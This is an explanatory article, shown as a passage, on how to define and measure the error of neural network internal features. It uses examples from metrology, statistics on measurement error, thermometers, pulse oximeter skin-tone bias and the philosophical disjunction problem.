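# How to specify and estimate the error of a neural network's internal features

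## The target, the internal feature and the reading

The error of a neural network's internal feature is the difference between the value the feature carries and the true value of the quantity it tracks. For instance, a language model may keep a count of the characters in the current line, and that count may be a few characters too low in long lines. Researchers cannot inspect such a count directly, so they fit an instrument to the network and take a reading from it, and the instrument has errors of its own. The concepts for distinguishing the feature's error from the instrument's errors come mostly from metrology, the science of measurement, and from epidemiology, where statisticians have long worked with imprecise records of what people ate or breathed.

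A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using weights set by training, and passes on a new list. The numbers in these lists are called activations. The activations at any one layer form a vector, which is a point in a space of many dimensions, and directions in that space can have a meaning. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the interest in such directions to an early finding that, in word models, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction represented gender. An internal feature is a direction, a subspace or a single unit whose value varies with some target quantity outside the network.

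The word "feature" is ambiguous. In *All of Joseph Bloom's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom notes that the early literature used it both for a property of the input and for the network's representation of that property. Bloom reports that people now tend to call the property a "feature" and the representation a "latent", but this usage is far from universal. It is safer to call the property the target quantity and the representation the internal feature.

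### Linear probes

At first researchers found internal features by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount how two groups went through individual neurons of recurrent networks in 2015 and 2016 and came upon some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. The systematic tool that followed was the probe, a small model that takes activations as its input and returns an estimate of the target. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum. If h is the vector of activations, the reading is

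M = w · h + b

where someone has chosen the weights w and the constant b to fit examples with known targets.

For targets that are categories, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) used probes of the form softmax(W h + b). The expression W h + b gives one score for each category, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Alain and Bengio fitted W and b separately at each layer and blocked the probe's training signal from reaching the network, so the probes didn't change it. On ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the error on validation images was 99% for a probe on the raw input and 31% for a probe on the last block, and it fell at nearly every step in between.

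Alain and Bengio suggest thinking of probes as thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. Like a good thermometer, a probe does not change what it measures. But a manufacturer calibrates a thermometer against reference temperatures long before anyone uses it, whereas a researcher usually fits a probe to labels for the same quantity it will report, in the same network under study. With enough adjustable weights, a probe can fit almost anything. The early layers of Inception v3, another image network, have a few million activations, so Alain and Bengio reduced the number before probing to keep the probe from memorising its examples, which would make its readings meaningless.

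A probe can have low test error even when the network has learned nothing, so overfitting is not the only difficulty. Alain and Bengio also probed a small digit-recognition network before training, when its weights were random, and the probes' test error still fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. The pixels already contained the digit's identity, the random layers happened to put it into a more convenient form, and the probes learned to extract it. Looking back on probing results from 2016 to 2019, Barez and colleagues still urge caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

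### Three quantities and one identity

Three numbers are in play for every input. T is the true value of the target quantity. U is the value of the internal feature, expressed in the same units as T. M is the reading that the probe returns. The total error of the reading then splits in two:

M − T = (M − U) + (U − T)

The reading error, M − U, comes from the probe, and the feature error, U − T, comes from the network. Suppose a line has 60 characters (T), the model's internal count is 57 (U), and the probe returns 58 (M). The feature error is −3 and the reading error is +1, but the researcher sees only the 58 and the 60 and so records an error of −2.

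In a comment on the forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an interpretability researcher described this distinction as "misrepresentation" versus "mismeasurement". The example is a cat detector that also fires at raccoons. It was found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The network's own cat detector may fire at raccoons, which is a feature error, or it may be sound and the autoencoder's training objective may have produced a direction slightly off from it, which is a reading error. Bloom is referring to reading error when he says that a study of how autoencoders pick up the first letters of words is about "measurement error in the SAE method" and not about how the model spells.

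The split is hard to carry out because U is visible only through a probe. An observed error of −2 could come from a perfect probe on a feature that is 2 low, a perfect feature under a probe that reads 2 low, or any other pair of errors that adds up to −2. More data of the same sort does not help, because it determines only the sum of the average feature error and the average probe error.

An accurate probe is weak evidence that the feature is accurate, because fitting the probe to T rewards a reading error that cancels the feature error. Suppose a count is 3 too low in computer code, and another direction in the activations marks whether the text is code. A probe with access to both will put weight on both and return the right count. The feature error of −3 and the reading error of +3 add up to a total error of zero, but any later layer that relies on the count alone still uses a number that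 is 3 too low.

Conversely, a probe can misread a feature that is exact. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in a circle inside language models. Projecting a circle onto one direction brings points from opposite sides together, so a probe limited to a single direction will misread such a feature.

Researchers have three ways round the obstacle:

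- They can work with a network in which they know the feature's value by construction, so that U needs no probe.
- They can read one feature with several probes of different design, since a fault in one design shifts only that probe's readings while a feature error shifts them all.
- They can intervene on the network, changing the activation by a set amount and checking whether the output changes as it would if the target had changed by that amount.

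Feature error is also undefined until we specify the target T and where U is in the network. OthelloGPT, a network trained on records of the board game Othello, shows how much the error depends on the target. According to Lee and colleagues, probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth layer. The network therefore seems to represent the board poorly if the target is colour, but almost perfectly if it is ownership. Philosophers were the first to face the problem of deciding which target a feature really has. The location of U matters because, according to the comment on misrepresentation, later layers may correct an earlier detector's mistakes, so an error in U at one layer need not be an error of the network as a whole.

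### Systematic and random error

Metrologists classify errors by how they behave when a measurement is repeated. In the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's common guides, defines systematic error as the component that "in replicate measurements remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Random error is the component that varies unpredictably. It is measured from the average that an infinite number of replicates would give, and its expectation is generally taken to be zero. The total error is the sum of the two. Averaging many repeated measurements shrinks the random error toward zero but doesn't change the systematic error, as the Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Types of Measurement Error* points out for dietary questionnaires. Removing the systematic error requires a correction, which can be made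 only if the error is known.

A neural network gives the same activations every time it receives the same input, apart from rounding in the hardware. Taken literally, the definition would therefore make every feature error systematic, including those that vary haphazardly between inputs. It is more useful to treat different inputs with the same true value as replicates, such as different lines of 60 characters. The error these lines share is then systematic, and the error that varies from line to line is random.

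The researcher then chooses which lines count as alike, and the border between the two kinds of error depends on that choice. Agronomists at Iowa State University likewise observe that, for measurement in general, seeing a pattern in the errors takes some knowledge of the true values, and the random part is whatever remains unexplained at the time. An error that looks random may turn out to have a pattern once someone records the right circumstance.

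### The bias function

The bias function makes that choice explicit. Let Z stand for any circumstances worth recording besides the target, such as the language of the text or the wording of a prompt. Then

b(t, z) = E[U − T | T = t, Z = z]

is the average feature error over all inputs whose true value is t and whose circumstances are z. What remains after subtracting it, U − T − b(T, Z), is the random part.

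An invented example shows how adding a circumstance changes the bias and the noise variance. Suppose half of the 60-character lines are prose and half are code, and the count averages 1 too low in prose and 5 too low in code, with a variance of 4 around each average. A researcher who ignores the kind of text will find a bias of −3 and a noise variance of 8. Half of that variance comes from the difference between prose and code, whose averages each lie 2 away from −3. Once the researcher records the kind of text, the same network has a bias of −1 in prose and −5 in code, with a noise variance of 4 in each.

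A few shapes of the bias function recur. The examples below are made up, and m is a central value such as the average line length.

| Shape | Bias function | In a character count |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | b = c | Every count is 2 too low |
| Gain | b = k · t | Every count is 5% too low: 1 short at 20 characters, 4 short at 80 |
| Compression | b = −c · (t − m), with c between 0 and 1 | Short lines come out too long, long lines too short |
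| Dependence on a circumstance | b(t, z) differs with z | Counts are right in prose and low in code |

Linear compression combines an offset and a gain. It has its own row because several unrelated mechanisms produce it, including saturation of the feature at high values and, as shown later, an ordinary way of fitting a scale. A feature can also mix shapes, for example by compressing in one language but not in another.

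### Features that answer yes or no

Many features track something that is either so or not, for example whether a sentence is in French. T and U are then 1 or 0, and two proportions describe the error completely at any given Z. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the feature marks as true, P(U = 1 | T = 1). Specificity is the share of false cases that it marks as false, P(U = 0 | T = 0). The bias function follows from them directly:

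b(1) = sensitivity − 1, and b(0) = 1 − specificity

The error can only be downward when T is 1 and only upward when T is 0, so it always depends on the target, unlike the independent noise in textbook models. The underlying activation is usually a continuous number, and someone has to set the cut-off above which it counts as a yes. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so both figures describe the feature together with its cut-off.

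An average over all cases can hide a feature's errors, because missed cases and false alarms can cancel out. For example, the French feature might have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. In a collection where a third of the sentences are French, the missed cases and the false alarms each come to 3.3% of the total, so the feature marks exactly the right share as French. In a collection where a tenth are French, the feature marks 13.5% as French with the same sensitivity and specificity.

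When there are more than two categories, one needs a full table of how often the feature shows each category for each true category. *Systematic examination error*, an entry in IUPAC's reference glossary for chemists, applies the metrologists' distinction between systematic and random error to this case. In its example the right answer is B, and one set of 29 examinations returns B 8 times, C 9 times, D 8 times and E 4 times. A second set returns B 16 times, C 9 times, E 4 times and never D. The wrong answers C and E make up the systematic error because they recur in both sets.

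### An activation has no units

A thermometer is marked in degrees, but an activation of 3.7 along some direction has no units. To get the reading U, we first have to choose a scale map, a rule that converts activations into the units of the target T. The usual choice is a straight line, U = α + β · a, where a is the activation and we fit α and β by least squares on cases with known targets.

This has an awkward consequence. If the raw activation contains a constant offset, α absorbs it. If it contains a gain, β absorbs that. Least squares with a constant term also forces the errors on the fitting data to average exactly zero. A researcher who fits a scale map in this way, checks the same data and reports that the feature has no bias on average has rediscovered a property of least squares. (An offset regains a meaning of its own where the network itself compares the feature with something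 else, as when a model sets its character count against a limit on line length.)

Bias then shows only at given values of T or Z, or on data with a different mix of them. Suppose for simplicity that the count that runs 1 low in prose and 5 low in code does so at every length. A scale map fitted to an even mixture of the two raises every value by 3. The average error is then zero, but the error is +2 in prose and −2 in code, so the same map applied to pure code gives counts that are 2 low on average. The fit can only shift both errors by the same amount, so the finding that holds for any choice of α is the gap of 4 between them.

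### Classical and Berkson error

Even a feature with no flaw except noise acquires a bias under some scale maps. The reason lies in a distinction that statisticians draw between two kinds of random error. Carroll and Ruppert (2002) put it in a line each in their course on the subject. In the classical model, one observes the real value plus error. In the Berkson model, the real value is what one observes plus error. Written for a feature:

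Classical: U = T + e, with e unrelated to T, so E[U | T = t] = t

Berkson: T = U + e, with e unrelated to U, so E[T | U = u] = u

According to *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, classical error comes from an imprecise device, and Berkson error comes from giving every member of a group the same value, usually the group's average. One data set can contain both. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* cites a study of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, in which some subjects had their own imprecise measurements, with classical error. The other subjects had no measurements, so the analysts assigned them the average for their area. These assigned values have Berkson error because the true exposures scatter around the average.

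A worked example shows how the two are related. Let line lengths average 50 characters with a variance of 100. Let the internal feature follow the classical model with a noise variance of 25, let both distributions be normal, and let the probe read the feature without error. The variance of U is then 125. The reliability ratio is the share of that variance which comes from the target:

ρ = var(T) / var(U) = 100 / 125 = 0.8

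On this scale the feature has no bias at any length: lines of 60 characters yield values that average 60. But suppose that the researcher fits the scale by least squares, predicting T from the feature. The slope of the fit is cov(T, U) / var(U) = 100/125, which is again 0.8, and the new value is

U* = 50 + 0.8 · (U − 50)

Statisticians call this step regression calibration. They predict the unobservable true variable by regression and then use the prediction in the main analysis, as *Regression analysis with categorized regression calibrated exposure* describes. A line of 60 characters, 10 above the mean, now gets a value of 58 on average, 8 above the mean. A line of 40 gets 42. The bias function is now b(t) = −0.2 · (t − 50). The researcher's choice of scale caused this compression.

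The new scale is still valid, because among all lines to which it assigns 58, the true lengths average 58. The error has changed from classical to Berkson, and the mean squared error has dropped from 25 to 20, of which 16 is leftover noise and 4 is squared bias. No scale for a noisy feature can be right on average both for each true value and for each reported value. Anyone who reports that a feature underestimates large values needs to say how they set the scale, because a least-squares fit to noisy data will produce that pattern even if the network distorts nothing.

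Noise causes a different problem when the feature is used in place of T in a further analysis. Suppose each character adds 2 millimetres to the printed width of a line, and a researcher estimates this slope by regressing width on the raw feature. The estimate will be 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 millimetres, however large the sample. The correlation also shrinks, by a factor of √0.8, or about 0.89. Using U* instead of U brings the slope back to 2, because Berkson error does not bias the slope of a simple regression. There is no exact factor for a yes/no outcome analysed by logistic regression, but *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* cites a result that the same ratio holds approximately when the effect is small to moderate or the error is small.

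Neural networks raise a problem that epidemiologists rarely face. The printed width depends on the true number of characters, but the model's own decision to start a new line depends on U, if the model uses the feature at all. A regression of the model's behaviour on U therefore needs no correction for the noise in U, because that noise also affects the behaviour. When M is used in place of U, only the reading error, M − U, shrinks the slope, so applying the factor of 0.8 would inflate the estimate. Choosing the right correction requires separating feature error from reading error, which is hard.

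The reliability ratio depends on the population of texts as well as on the feature. In a set of texts whose line lengths have a variance of 25 instead of 100, the same feature with the same noise has a reliability ratio of 25/50, or 0.5, and a scale fitted on the first set is wrong for the second. The noise variance may well carry over from one set of texts to another, but the ratio of 0.8 will not unless the targets are equally spread out. Carroll and Ruppert treat the borrowing of error estimates from other data sets as a separate topic, which they call transportability.

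### Two things called calibration

In metrology, calibration means comparing readings with reference values to fix the scale map and estimate the remaining error. Machine-learning researchers more often use the word for stated probabilities. A probe like Alain and Bengio's returns a probability for each category. If it is calibrated in this second sense, then when it gives a category a probability of 0.8, the case belongs to that category 80% of the time. This is the Berkson condition, E[T | M = m] = m, applied to the probe's output.

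A probe can be well calibrated but unable to tell classes apart, or the reverse. In a collection where a tenth of the sentences are French, a probe that returns 0.1 for every sentence is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell French from anything else. Another probe might return 0.6 for every French sentence and 0.4 for every other. Its probabilities are badly calibrated, yet a cut-off at 0.5 gives 100% sensitivity and specificity.

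## Designed and learned measuring instruments

A platinum resistance thermometer measures temperature through the electrical resistance of a thin platinum wire or film, which rises as the metal gets warmer. Above 0 °C the resistance closely follows a simple law:

R(t) = R₀ · (1 + A · t + B · t²)

Here t is the temperature in degrees Celsius and R₀ is the resistance at 0 °C, which is 100 ohms in the most common industrial type. The international standard for these sensors gives A as 3.9083 × 10⁻³ and B as −5.775 × 10⁻⁷, so near room temperature each degree adds about 0.39 ohms. The instrument sends a small current through the platinum, measures the voltage, calculates the resistance and solves the equation for t. Its maker first chose to measure temperature, then picked a material that responds to it in a known way.

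### From a sensor to an instrument

No two sensors have exactly the same R₀, A and B, so the maker has to calibrate each one. An article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine describes calibration as the process that turns a temperature sensor into a measuring instrument. Calibration requires measurement standards, which are objects whose temperatures are stable and known. For example, water, ice and vapour coexist only at 0.01 °C, and gallium melts at 29.76 °C.

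Calibration has two steps. *Terminology*, part of the documentation for the calibration program calibr8, describes them using the official definition. The first step relates known values to the instrument's responses. For a platinum thermometer, this means measuring the resistance at several known temperatures and fitting R₀, A and B. The second step uses the same relation in reverse to find an unknown temperature from a resistance.

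Few thermometer factories keep the best temperature standards themselves, so they compare their sensors with a reference thermometer, which a laboratory has compared with a better one, and so on up to a national institute that maintains the fixed points. Metrologists call this unbroken chain of comparisons traceability. Every link adds some uncertainty, but the chain puts thermometers from different factories on the same temperature scale.

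In *Calibration*, the philosopher Eran Tal (2017) distinguishes an indication, which is the final state of a measuring process (a voltage, say), from the feature of the object that someone wants to know. Calibration establishes a reliable relation between the two, and for Tal that means modelling the measuring process itself. For the thermometer, the model has to include the current, the cable and the surroundings as well as the platinum. Mari, in *Models of the Measurement Process*, similarly holds that a result has to be inferred from the output using both the calibration data and a model of the measuring system.

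This view explains why a calibration can fail even when the sensor has not changed. In *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept*, Phillips, Estler and colleagues emphasise the conditions under which calibration results are valid. For example, if the maker calibrates a sensor in stirred liquid, which carries heat away quickly, and the user hangs it in still air, the current will warm the sensor more than it did during calibration.

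### An error budget

An error budget lists each source of error and its size. The University of Reading's *Determining the Measurement Function*, which deals with satellite instruments, starts with an equation that links the target to all the inputs, including the calibration parameters. The equation can then be used to calculate how an error in any input affects the result.

The budget below is for an imagined 100-ohm sensor in a room at 20 °C. The figures are invented but realistic.

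| Source | How it arises | Error before correction | Uncertainty left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead resistance | The cable adds 0.4 ohms to the sensor's resistance | 1.0 °C too high | 0.04 °C |
| Self-heating | A current of 1 milliampere produces 0.11 milliwatts of heat, and each milliwatt warms the sensor by 0.3 °C | 0.03 °C too high | 0.01 °C |
| Drift | Strain and contamination raise the resistance by 0.02 ohms in a year | 0.05 °C too high | 0.03 °C |
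| Calibration | The reference thermometer has an uncertainty of its own | Unknown sign | 0.02 °C |

If the remaining uncertainties are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 0.055 °C. An engineer can work out the first two errors, and how they will change, before taking a reading. For example, copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree, so a cable that warms by 10 °C adds another 0.04 °C to the reading. Knowing how the cable's resistance causes an error also lets the engineer remove that error by using four wires instead of two. One pair carries the current and the other measures the voltage across the sensor alone.

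An error budget covers only the errors that someone has thought of. For example, the table has no line for moisture inside the sensor's housing, which can let current leak past the platinum and lower the measured resistance.

### Two thermometers learned from data

A model can also learn to measure temperature from examples, without anyone writing down a law. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, built two such models from a public data set of air-quality readings. Both have the same form as a linear probe and take absolute and relative humidity as inputs. Model A also takes readings from two chemical sensors, one for carbon monoxide and one for nitrogen oxides, while model B uses sensors for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide instead. Žliobaitė fitted both models on the first 60% of the record, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the last 20%, by which time the relation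 between the sensor readings and temperature could have shifted.

The two models did about equally well on three standard tests:

- On accuracy, their mean squared errors were similar, with the largest at about 2 squared degrees. That corresponds to a typical error of about 1.4 °C.
- On calibration, in the machine-learning sense, Žliobaitė put intervals around each prediction that should contain the true value 10%, 20% and up to 90% of the time. The share they actually contained was roughly right for both models.
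- On robustness, she added random noise to the inputs, and the errors of both models grew at a similar rate.

She then subtracted B's estimate from A's for each test case. The difference was between about −0.3 and +0.4 °C and varied systematically with the true temperature, which ranged from roughly 15 to 30 °C. In the terms of the previous section, the two models have different bias functions.

Žliobaitė calls the missing property measurement stability. The measurement of a quantity is stable if

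m₁(φ₁(o), c) ≈ m₂(φ₂(o), c)

for every pair of admissible models m₁ and m₂, every observation o and every context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning. The functions φ₁ and φ₂ turn the observation into the inputs that each model uses. The sign ≈ allows for harmless changes of scale, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A model is admissible if it comes from the same training protocol and objective and differs only in things that the usual tests leave open, such as a retraining on new data.

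A robustness test changes the input while keeping the model fixed, whereas a stability test changes the model while keeping the observation fixed. Testing a single model therefore cannot establish stability, because a second model that passes all the same tests might still give a different temperature. When two admissible models give different results, Žliobaitė concludes that the measurement is not well defined, rather than that one model is right and the other wrong.

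That conclusion is stronger than her experiment supports. The models disagree by only a few tenths of a degree, so they agree with each other much better than with the true temperature. Designed thermometers can disagree by more. The industrial standard allows an ordinary (class B) platinum sensor to be off by 0.4 °C at 20 °C, and by more at higher temperatures. Two sensors that meet it can therefore differ by 0.8 °C at 20 °C, and nobody concludes that they fail to measure temperature. The definition sets no tolerance for ≈, so it doesn't determine whether a difference of 0.3 °C is a failure.

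The demonstration also uses only two models, whose inputs Žliobaitė chose by hand. Least squares returns the same weights every time it runs on the same data and inputs, so repeating the fit would have produced no disagreement. Her result shows that the choice of inputs matters, but it doesn't measure how much disagreement comes from the randomness of training a large network.

Agreement would not have proved much either. Suppose both models have a shared bias s(T), and each adds a bias of its own:

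A − T = s(T) + d_A(T) + noise

B − T = s(T) + d_B(T) + noise

Subtracting one from the other removes s(T) completely, so comparing even a hundred models would not reveal it. A shared bias is quite likely here. Relative humidity is the absolute humidity divided by the most the air can hold at that temperature, so the two humidity readings together nearly determine the temperature, but the relation is curved. Both models approximate it with a weighted sum, so both will probably err in the same direction where the curve bends.

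If two models disagree systematically about the same quantity, at least one of them is biased, and a researcher can discover this without knowing any true values. Accuracy also limits disagreement, because two readings that are each within 1 °C of the truth cannot differ by more than 2 °C. That limit holds only where someone has checked the accuracy. Stability therefore matters most in new conditions and for quantities that have no reference instrument, and both often apply to the internal features of neural networks.

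### The pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter is partly designed and partly learned. It is a small clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates arterial oxygen saturation, the percentage of the haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. As *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026) explains, it sends light of two wavelengths, 660 and 940 nanometres, through the tissue. Haemoglobin absorbs the two differently depending on whether it carries oxygen. The arteries also swell with each heartbeat, so the light that gets through has a steady part (DC) and a small pulsing part (AC). The device computes

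R = (AC₆₆₀ / DC₆₆₀) / (AC₉₄₀ / DC₉₄₀)

Dividing by the steady part should remove the effect of skin colour. If pigment blocks half of the red light, it halves both AC₆₆₀ and DC₆₆₀ and leaves their ratio unchanged.

Living tissue scatters light in complicated ways, so no exact physical formula converts R into a saturation. Manufacturers therefore lower the oxygen levels of healthy volunteers, measure the true saturation of arterial blood samples with a laboratory instrument, and fit a curve. A common textbook approximation is 110 − 25 · R, so a ratio of 0.76 gives a reading of 91%. This curve is the device's scale map, and there is no fixed reference, like the melting point of gallium, to check it against. Engineers can simulate a finger on the bench, but draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), advises manufacturers against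 using such simulators to judge the accuracy of saturation readings.

### Errors that depend on skin pigmentation

The curve depended on the volunteers' skin pigmentation. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* recounts that a laboratory studying skin pigmentation had already found that three common makes of oximeter read too high at low oxygen levels. The problem drew wider attention when Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests in the records of about 10,000 patients. They looked for occult hypoxemia, a dangerously low saturation that the oximeter misses. According to *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, they defined it as a true saturation below 88% with a reading between 92% and 96%. It was almost three times as common in Black patients as in White patients in both groups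 they examined.

Sjoding and colleagues had only the race entered in the medical record, which is a rough proxy for skin colour. The 2026 study of skin tone measured it directly with a spectrophotometer. The study tested five oximeters on more than 900 critically ill adults in 24 English intensive care units, with over 11,000 measurements, according to HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026). All five devices read higher on darker skin, by up to 1.5 percentage points on average.

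A shift of about one point in the average error can noticeably increase the number of dangerous misses. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, readings were on average 3.5 points too high in White children and 4.3 points too high in Black children, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points in both groups. Occult hypoxemia occurred in 5.8% of cases for White children and 9.6% for Black children. If the errors follow a normal distribution and a miss is any error beyond a fixed size, the extra 0.8 points alone would raise the rate from 5.8% to about 7.9%, which is within the study's interval of 6.3% to 14.5% for Black children.

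In adults, the noise differs between groups as well. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists one study of 151,070 patients in which the average error was −0.2 points for White patients and +0.6 for Black patients, with standard deviations of 6.3 and 9.1. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, which used records from US veterans' hospitals, also found a larger bias and worse precision in Black patients. Subtracting a constant from the readings of Black patients would remove the difference in bias but leave the extra noise. Some of the noise probably doesn't come from the oximeter, because in the study of children the reading and the blood sample were typically four minutes apart, long enough for the true saturation to change.

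Data from sleep medicine suggest that the bias may grow as saturation falls. Doctors often count a breathing interruption only if saturation drops by at least 4 points. HealthDay's *Pulse Oximetry-Based Scoring May Miss Sleep Apnea Events in Black Patients* (2026) reports that the proportion of interruptions meeting this criterion was about 20% lower in Black participants than in White participants, in two separate cohorts. A scoring method based on heart rate detected events at similar rates in both groups. A constant offset cannot explain the shortfall, because it cancels when one reading is subtracted from another, but a bias that grows as saturation falls would make every drop look smaller than it is. Physiological differences between the groups could also contribute.

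The consequences for patients are harder to establish. A study of 87,971 patients linked hidden hypoxemia to organ dysfunction and death, but the systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found the evidence on disparities in clinical outcomes insufficient for firm conclusions.

### A mechanism found after the error

Skin colour still affects the reading, even though dividing AC by DC should remove the effect of pigment. The likely reason is that most oximeters use light-emitting diodes, which emit a band of wavelengths instead of a single one. Melanin, the main skin pigment, absorbs the shorter wavelengths more strongly, so the red light that passes through dark skin has a slightly longer wavelength on average. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs that light less, so the red pulse shrinks, R falls and the reading rises. On the textbook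 curve, a fall in R from 0.76 to 0.70 turns a true 91% into a reading of 92.5%. The effect should be larger at low saturation, when more of the haemoglobin lacks oxygen.

Blaney and Fantini (2026), in *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, simulated this bias. The calibration curve depended on the amount of melanin with broad-band diodes but not with single-wavelength lasers. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, also attribute the bias to the broad-band light source and propose using single-wavelength sources instead. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study in people, found the bias in diode-based oximeters but not in a laser-based one. This agrees with the simulations, though "eliminates" may be too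 strong because a small study can miss a small bias.

The error was therefore predictable from the optics, but it was first found through comparisons with blood samples. Designers could have dealt with it earlier. *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias* (Ferrari, Quaresima and Scholkmann, 2022) points out that a related type of instrument, which detects jaundice in newborns through the skin, already uses several wavelengths to correct for melanin.

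### What regulators ask for

The usual summary of an oximeter's accuracy is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. It can hide a bias in one group. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points for everyone, and the device is unbiased for three quarters of the volunteers but reads 3 points high on average for the rest. The root mean square error is √(4 + 0.25 · 9) = 2.5 points, which is under the customary limit of 3.

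The FDA's 2025 draft would keep that limit and add a test of how bias varies with true saturation and skin tone, in effect a bias function b(t, z). It recommends at least 150 healthy volunteers and 3,000 pairs of readings and blood measurements, with at least a quarter of the volunteers in each of three skin-tone groups. The largest difference in bias between groups should be below 3.5 points for saturations from 70% to 85%, and below 1.5 points above 85%. The volunteers must not be people whose data were used to set the calibration curve, because a least-squares fit will look unbiased on its own data, as the previous section explained.

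These recommendations are voluntary and still in draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it has moved up to the second tier of priorities for fiscal 2027, which the agency will publish if resources permit. The existing guidance, from 2013, is also voluntary. According to Sleep Review, only 25% of FDA clearance summaries for oximeters since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour. Some manufacturers now report tests on different skin colours anyway. Philips (2026) says that the accuracy of its newly cleared sensor varies by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin for saturations of 85% to 100%.

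### Designed and learned instruments compared

| | Platinum thermometer | Pulse oximeter | Learned temperature model | Internal feature of a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the target | The maker, before building it | The maker, before building it | The researcher, by choosing the training labels | Nobody in advance; a researcher proposes one afterwards |
| What fixes the scale | A physical law and fixed points | A curve fitted to volunteers | Least squares on the training data | A scale map that the researcher fits |
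| Which errors are predictable | Lead resistance, self-heating and usually the direction of drift | The effect of pigment, given a model of the light source | Errors from forcing a straight line onto a known curve | Those whose mechanism someone has worked out |
| What happens on rebuilding or retraining | The same law holds, and recalibration restores the scale | A new sensor or algorithm may need new trials | New inputs or new data can change the bias function | The feature may lie along another direction and have other errors |

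Designed and learned instruments differ most clearly in their targets. A thermometer that reads 1 °C too high is in error because its maker built it to measure temperature. A language model's developers usually train it to predict text without asking for a character count, so any purpose an internal character count has must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the way training selected it.

The difference in predictability between designed and learned instruments is smaller than it looks. The oximeter's designers had not removed its bias, and anyone who knows how humidity works can anticipate an error that the learned thermometers likely share. Predicting an error depends on having a correct model of the process that produces the reading. A designer starts with part of that model, while a researcher studying a trained network has to reconstruct it.

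A probe fitted to one network is usually useless on a retrained copy, because the same quantity may lie along a different direction there. To apply Žliobaitė's test, a researcher would have to find the feature in each network, fit a scale map for each and compare the mapped values on the same inputs. But the fitted maps would absorb any constant offset or gain, so the test could detect only other differences, such as one network undercounting in code and the other in prose.

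## When a horse detector fires at a cow

Suppose an image network has an internal feature that is active for every picture of a horse, and also for a dark photograph of a cow. The feature could be a horse detector making a mistake, or a detector of "horse or cow at night" working correctly. The activations are the same under both descriptions, but the feature error on the cow photograph is 1 under the first and 0 under the second.

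The case comes from *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between a philosopher and an AI alignment researcher that applies an old puzzle about minds to neural networks. Philosophers wanted to explain in purely physical terms what makes a brain state about one thing rather than another. Early theories, whose best-known proponent was Fred Dretske, held that a state represents whatever it carries information about. But a state mistakenly set off by a cow also carries information about cows, so by these theories it represents cows too. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in "horse or cow at night".

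### Why correlation cannot decide

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures, 100 show horses, 20 show cows at night and 880 show other things. The feature is active only for the horses and the night cows. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

| Proposed target | Sensitivity | Specificity | Mutual information with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
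| Horse | 100% | 97.8% | 0.39 bits |
| Horse or cow at night | 100% | 100% | 0.53 bits |

The disjunction scores highest, and would do so with any other numbers. Mutual information between a feature and a target cannot exceed the feature's entropy, and a target that exactly matches the feature's firing pattern reaches that limit. Every feature has such a target: the set of inputs that activate it. So an analyst who always chooses the best-correlated target from a long enough list of candidates will never find an error.

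Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, show the same weakness with a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image. At first the wearer reaches left for objects on the right, and the error shows up only in such behavior. The flip is reversible, so the wearer's visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's. A fitted scale map would also hide the mistake, because least squares would give the slope the opposite sign.

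Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987. Cows at night activate the horse state only because horses do, whereas horses would activate it even if cows did not. One could look for this pattern in a network by retraining it, first without night cows and then without horses. However, both responses may depend on something else, such as a horse-shaped outline, in which case there is as much reason to call the outline the target as the horse.

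### What training selected the feature for

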